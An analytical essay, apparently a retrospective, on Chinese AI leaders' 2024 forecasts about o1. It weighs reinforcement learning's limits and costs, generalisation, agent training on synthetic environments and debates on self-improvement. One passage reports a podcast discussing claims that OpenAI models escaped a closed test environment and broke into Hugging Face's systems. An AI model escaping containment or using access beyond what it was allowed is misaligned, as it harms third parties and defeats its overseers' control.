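| Before RL | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | about 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has more than quadrupled the average score, but the model can no longer solve problem B.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts before RL than after it. During another training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could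 also solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could.

Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain this, because the pattern also appeared in programming, where code has to pass a set of tests. In the same study, distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought, did extend the range of problems the trained model could solve. The small models could evidently learn more than they did from RL.

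Yue and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with modest amounts of RL, and left open whether more RL would change the result. Ring-Zero's trillion-parameter run partly answers this. Early in training, pass@1024 rose, so the model was solving problems it had previously failed in 1,024 attempts. Later, pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept rising. Tang and colleagues call these phases "discovery" and "sharpening". They still agree with Yue and colleagues about the limit of RL, and write that it cannot supply mathematical ideas absent from pretraining.

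Their distillation result is some evidence against a fixed limit. The 104-billion-parameter model scored about 71% on AIME 2024 after its own RL, but 86% after training on the larger model's solutions, so it was capable of much better reasoning than it had reached by trial and error. Other work continues the debate, including a June 2026 paper whose title directly contradicts Yue and colleagues, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*.

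The distinction matters less for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model could already do every step, but completing the task is in practice a new ability. A few hundred attempts at a short problem cannot reveal this gain.

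### What further scaling would cost

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), accepts that RL improves models but argues that it uses computing power very inefficiently. His main evidence is two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. They show that 100 times more inference compute raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raises it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that RL would need a 10,000-fold increase to match what a 100-fold increase in inference achieves. OpenAI's chart for its next reasoning model, o3, is roughly consistent with this, as the score rises from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

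Ord attributed the success of RL up to then to its tiny starting scale. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, as it appeared to with xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimated that a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL, and he expected cheap scaling to end after about one more tenfold increase.

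Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is too thin for such a precise ratio. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. His own readings of the o1 chart imply a factor nearer 4,000 than 10,000. The reply also notes that better recipes change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a minor expense.

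Epoch AI's second point, which is harder for Ord to answer, is that RL also lets models complete tasks they couldn't complete before with any amount of inference compute. An exchange rate between RL and inference compute therefore leaves out part of what RL contributes. Epoch AI still agrees with Ord that much of the benefit comes through longer outputs, which cost money every time someone uses the model.

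Ord's arithmetic about the starting point is sound, and it means developers could not keep multiplying RL budgets as they had between o1 and o3. His forecast that progress from RL would soon become impractical depends much more on training recipes staying the same. Models improved a great deal in 2026, but the leading companies do not publish enough to show how much of the improvement came from more RL and how much from better methods or pretraining.

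### Beyond mathematics and code

The evidence on generalisation is weaker than the evidence on scaling. Most of the experiments train and test models on mathematics. All seven of Ring-Zero's main tests are mathematical. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together and found smooth improvement in both. This shows that RL works in both fields, but not that skill in one helps with the other.

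*Kimi k1.5* reports a more direct test. Moonshot trained a smaller model by RL on mathematics problems alone, and its scores in physics, chemistry and biology rose along with its mathematics scores. These subjects have definite answers and often need calculation, so the result is good evidence of transfer to neighbouring fields but little evidence about writing or legal advice.

The finished model's gains were also uneven. A version of k1.5 that gave short answers scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, far above the 39.2% of the best competing model in Moonshot's comparison. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 87.4%, slightly below several of those competitors. Knowledge tests depend heavily on recall, which RL does little to improve, and the models differed in many other ways. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if RL helped most on problems like those used in training.

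A model that improves on familiar problems may not improve on others, even within mathematics. When Khatri and colleagues used small batches of problems for each update, the model kept getting better at held-back problems like those in its training set but stalled early on outside tests. Larger batches, longer chains of thought and larger models all seemed to help generalisation, though Khatri and colleagues did not study the question fully.

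Developers have also found ways to reward answers that fixed rules can't check. Late in Ring-Zero's training, answers became too varied for such rules, so Tang and colleagues had another language model compare them with a reference answer. This loosens Zhu's restriction to clear-cut tasks, although someone still has to supply the reference answer. Epoch AI reports that much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into applying RL to fields beyond mathematics and programming. Developers would have less reason to build tasks and graders for each new field if reasoning skill carried over freely from mathematics and programming.

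## Longer thinking, agents and the 18-month forecast

Yang expected o1 to change how developers divide their computing power between training and inference. In Geopolitechs' translation, he said training might keep needing more, but inference compute would probably grow faster. He thought products would change as a result and start-ups would have more to do.

### What longer thinking costs

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose one model answers a question directly in 500 tokens, while another writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer of the same length. Both models are as large as Moonshot's K2, generate 100 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens.

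| | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 500 | 20,500 |
| Time to finish | 5 seconds | 3 minutes 25 seconds |
| Cost | half a cent | about 20 cents |
| Replies that use as much compute as K2's pretraining | 93 billion | 2.3 billion |

The last row follows from the training formula. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about two. K2's pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens therefore used as much computing power as generating 46.5 trillion tokens would. A service answering 100 million questions a day would generate that many tokens in two and a half years with direct replies, but in 23 days with reasoning. The real gap is somewhat larger because each new token takes more computation to generate as the context grows.

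The arithmetic supports Yang's forecast, but RL makes training and inference harder to separate. Much of RL consists of the model generating attempts, so longer thinking also increases the computing power needed for training. Jiang treated it as certain that demand for inference would soar and that RL training would need ever more computing power. He expected demand for faster chips to soar too, since o1 could take several seconds over a query.

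Jiang said it was uncertain whether the models themselves had to keep growing. If they did, he said, demand might return to "quadratic" growth, because doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples the training load.

### Products that take their time

Yang saw the delay as a problem for product design. Some users want an immediate answer, so developers have to decide when a better result is worth the wait. He expected products to move from instant chat towards assistants that work for longer. He had already spoken in Tianjin of tasks that take a person hours.

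Extra thinking doesn't always improve the result. When Moonshot's K0-math had trouble with easy problems, it sometimes took needlessly complicated steps, according to KrASIA. Alibaba tried to combine quick and slow answering in one model, Qwen3, but later released separate versions. Many customers still wanted a cheap, controllable model for large batches of simple jobs, according to TMTPost's account of an essay by Lin Junyang, who had led Qwen's development.

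Moonshot made a similar compromise with K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* explains that the chat version has fewer tools and takes fewer turns using them so that it stays fast. The company also stored much of the model at lower numerical precision, which roughly doubled its speed.

Slower products still arrived. Moonshot's additions by April 2026 included a coding tool, a research tool and Agent Swarm, which runs several agents together, according to Ermao in *Kimi's problem is not with its competitors, but with its starting point*. Yang was right that a new kind of product would appear, but instant chat has survived alongside it.

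### Two routes for start-ups

Yang said companies with plenty of computing power could invent algorithms that improved base models, while those with less could post-train a model for a specialised field and reach top performance there. Moonshot took the first route, and Cursor took the second when it turned Moonshot's K2.5 into a coding model.

*KARL* (2026) shows how a developer can follow the second route without a large supply of expert-written questions. The agent's task is to answer questions from a collection of documents. One model reads the documents and a few sample questions, then writes new questions with answers. The pipeline removes duplicates, has a model attempt each question several times, and filters the questions by how often the attempts succeed. Another model then checks the quality of the remaining questions, and those that pass are used for RL. Training on several kinds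 of task together is meant to help the agent generalise.

Jiang was more worried about money. He told the panel that the largest companies were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on base models, and that fewer competitors would be able to keep up as scaling continued. He saw more room in applications. His concern also applies to Yang's second group, because a small company can post-train a strong model only if somebody with a large budget lets others build on its model. Cursor could post-train K2.5 because Moonshot had released the model's parameters.

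### What "open" reinforcement learning meant

Near the end of the panel, Zhang asked what the guests hoped to see in the next 18 months, to 19 March 2026. Yang said the most important milestone would be "open reinforcement learning", in which a system would interact with users in real environments, plan for itself and complete tasks. He said o1 had made this direction more certain, and that it was probably the last major problem on the road to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. When Zhang asked whether breakthroughs could come within 18 months, Yang answered "Absolutely."

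"Open" almost certainly means open-ended here, not open-source. Yang explained the term by talking about users and environments and did not mention releasing code or models.

This kind of RL differs from training on mathematics because the agent's actions change the situation it is working in. For example, an airline booking agent might look up a booking, read the fare rules, ask the customer a question and cancel the flight. A program would then check whether the customer has the right refund. If the agent cancels before reading the rules, it may be unable to undo the mistake, whereas a wrong line in a mathematical argument does no harm if the model later corrects it.

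*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, describes what the agent learns as

*P*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *ρ*ₜ | do(*a*ₜ), *s*ₜ)

This is the probability of the next state *s*ₜ₊₁ and the reward *ρ*ₜ when the agent itself takes action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. The "do" distinguishes this from watching someone else take the action. Suppose the airline's records come from experienced clerks who cancelled only refundable tickets. A model trained on those records might conclude that cancelling always produces a refund. An agent that cancels tickets of every kind in a simulator will learn that some cancellations produce no refund.

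Zhu gave his forecast on a five-level scale:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| L1 | Holds a conversation |
| L2 | Reasons through complex problems |
| L3 | Acts as an agent and changes the physical world |
| L4 | Discovers and creates new knowledge |
| L5 | Coordinates and optimises whole systems |

He put o1 at L2 for some specific tasks. Within 18 months he hoped to see L3 in use, with AI moving from "Copilot" to "Autopilot" in certain settings, and perhaps early signs of L4. He was thinking partly of robots. His team's four-legged robots had once needed manual tuning for each environment, but after large-scale training on synthetic data they could cross varied terrain with one set of strategies.

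### Agents by March 2026

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025 and K2 Thinking on 6 November (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). To train K2 as an agent, the company collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. Language models simulated the users and the tools' responses, and Moonshot kept the attempts that met a written standard. It then applied RL in real and synthetic environments.

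K2 Thinking could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. Earlier models deteriorated after 30 to 50 steps, according to NVIDIA's *kimi k2 thinking* (2025). In tests of web research, Moonshot AI allowed it up to 300 steps and 24,000 tokens of reasoning per step, or 7.2 million tokens in all. That limit is 360 times the reasoning in the hypothetical reply above, though a typical run would use less. When the record of a run outgrew the model's context, the software hid the earlier tool results.

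K2 Thinking could keep working for a long time, but it still failed many of its tasks. It scored 60.2% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, compared with a human baseline of 29.2%. It also scored 71.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but only 47.1% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks.

These results came 14 months after the panel and bear out much of Yang's forecast. Models had learned, partly through RL, to plan and use tools over hundreds of steps. His forecast about real environments and users is more doubtful. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) observes that synthetic data was central to the agent training of K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and several other leading models, according to their technical reports.

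Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) gives two practical reasons for not training a research agent only on the live web. Websites change, so the same action can produce different results from one week to the next, which can make learning unstable. Each call to an outside service also costs money, and RL needs many calls. *Agent World Model* (2026) therefore describes a way to generate environments automatically. The method produced 1,000 environments, each a working program with its own database, covering areas such as shopping, finance and travel. Each RL training step used 1,024 copies of these environments.

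Training in an imitation shop may well help an agent do better in a real one, but Yang had described a system that learned from contact with users, and by March 2026 that was still far from the usual method. In an essay published a week after the 18 months ended, Lin presents "agentic thinking" as the next phase of AI and says that future competition will depend on better environments. Zhu's forecast was about as accurate as Yang's. In software, agents had reached the "Autopilot" he hoped for in certain settings, but his definition of L3 also included changing the physical world. His prediction of "early signs" of L4 was too vague to be proved wrong.

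Moonshot's Kimi K3 came too late to count towards the forecast. *Who is Zhilin Yang?* (Combs, 2026) reports that US stocks fell after K3's debut in July 2026, but investors' reactions are poor evidence of how well a model works as an agent.

OpenAI's models provided a more direct and alarming case of agents acting in a real environment, though nobody had intended them to. A podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face, Kimi K3's "DeepSeek Moment"*, discusses reports that the models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

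### Yang's three stages

On 25 March 2026, six days after the 18 months ended, Yang spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing. Red Star News reported that he divided the training of large models into three stages:

1. In 2023 and 2024, developers relied on natural data, mostly from the internet, with a small amount of human labelling.
2. In 2025 they put more weight on RL, using verifiable tasks that people had selected.
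3. From 2026, AI would increasingly lead the research.

In the third stage, he said, each researcher would have a large supply of tokens to create new tasks and environments. AI would define the most suitable reward for each environment and even explore new model architectures, so research would gradually speed up.

The dates fit what he had said about o1, since RL became central in the year after the panel. But his second stage implies that "open" RL had not arrived by the end of 2025, because people were still choosing the tasks. *KARL* and *Agent World Model* already use models for part of that work. Letting AI define the rewards goes further, and developers would still have to ask whether a reward measures what they want.

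### Whether it was the last major problem

That question came up in September 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke to three researchers about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. They were John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and chief scientist of Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), by Zhang Yaqi, gives a summary and partial transcript in Chinese.

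All three saw goal-setting as a serious obstacle. Schulman said post-training teams need many people to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. O'Neill distinguished research with a clear target, which AI can already pursue, from science in which nobody can state the target in advance. His example of the second kind was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games when Alec Radford, at OpenAI, chose to predict the next token of large amounts of text. Nobody would have found that goal by getting better at games. Schulman recalled that people at OpenAI had doubted next-token prediction would work, because the important parts of language make up so little of the prediction error.

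According to Millidge, a self-improving system would have to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose another goal, and keep doing this for a long time without going astray. An agent that completes 300 steps towards a goal somebody else has set does only part of this.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it, was also unsolved. O'Neill described how Cursor tests an updated version of its Composer model every five hours and deploys it if it has improved. This is close to what Yang had in mind, but O'Neill said that a model trained by imitation for a single company or task starts to lose general abilities after a few hundred small updates, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. RL changes the parameters less, so the model keeps more of its earlier abilities but gains little new knowledge. Millidge added that a base model trained indefinitely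 eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep starting again with new ones.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, objects more fundamentally to the methods developers chose. In China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025), he argues, like Yang, that AI is reaching the limits of human data and that continual learning will be central to what follows. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. K2 Thinking's long runs are evidence that synthetic practice can produce useful agents, but not that those agents can keep learning after training ends.

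Yang's two claims are therefore hard to reconcile. If "open" RL means training agents to complete long tasks, the breakthroughs came within 18 months, but it was not the last major problem, because goal-setting and continual learning remain unsolved. If it also means learning indefinitely from real users, it might be the last major problem, but it did not arrive in that time.

The three researchers' own forecasts suggest they thought much work remained. Schulman forecast that AI would take three to four years to surpass the best human experts at all cognitive work done on a computer. Millidge forecast about five years, and O'Neill five to ten.

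### Productivity and a tenfold economy

Yang had introduced o1 by asking whether AI would raise productivity by 5% to 10% or GDP tenfold. He gave no date for either. Tenfold growth over 20 years would require about 12% a year. By comparison, China's growth of nearly 10% a year in the three decades after 1978 was among the fastest that any large economy has sustained. A productivity gain of 5% to 10% over 20 years would add only a quarter to half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

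The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, close to its usual pace. At that rate it would be 1.8 times as large after 20 years. In the September discussion, Patel agreed that AI's economic effect had so far been modest, but argued that this could change abruptly. He said chess programs improved steadily for decades, yet switched from almost always losing to human experts to almost always beating them once they passed human strength.

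An economy has more bottlenecks than a chess game. Suppose every product needs two equal halves of work, and AI makes one half ten times as fast but leaves the other unchanged. The time required falls to 55% of the original (0.5 + 0.05), so output rises only 1.8-fold. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do 90% of the work to raise output tenfold.

Schulman described the same problem in his own field, where a model may write far more code than a person but doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive, because its weak judgement and poor self-checking still slow the work. He still expected AI researchers to become ten times as productive within two years, and Millidge agreed. O'Neill thought it would take five to ten years, because there was a limit to how fast he could absorb results and choose the next experiment.
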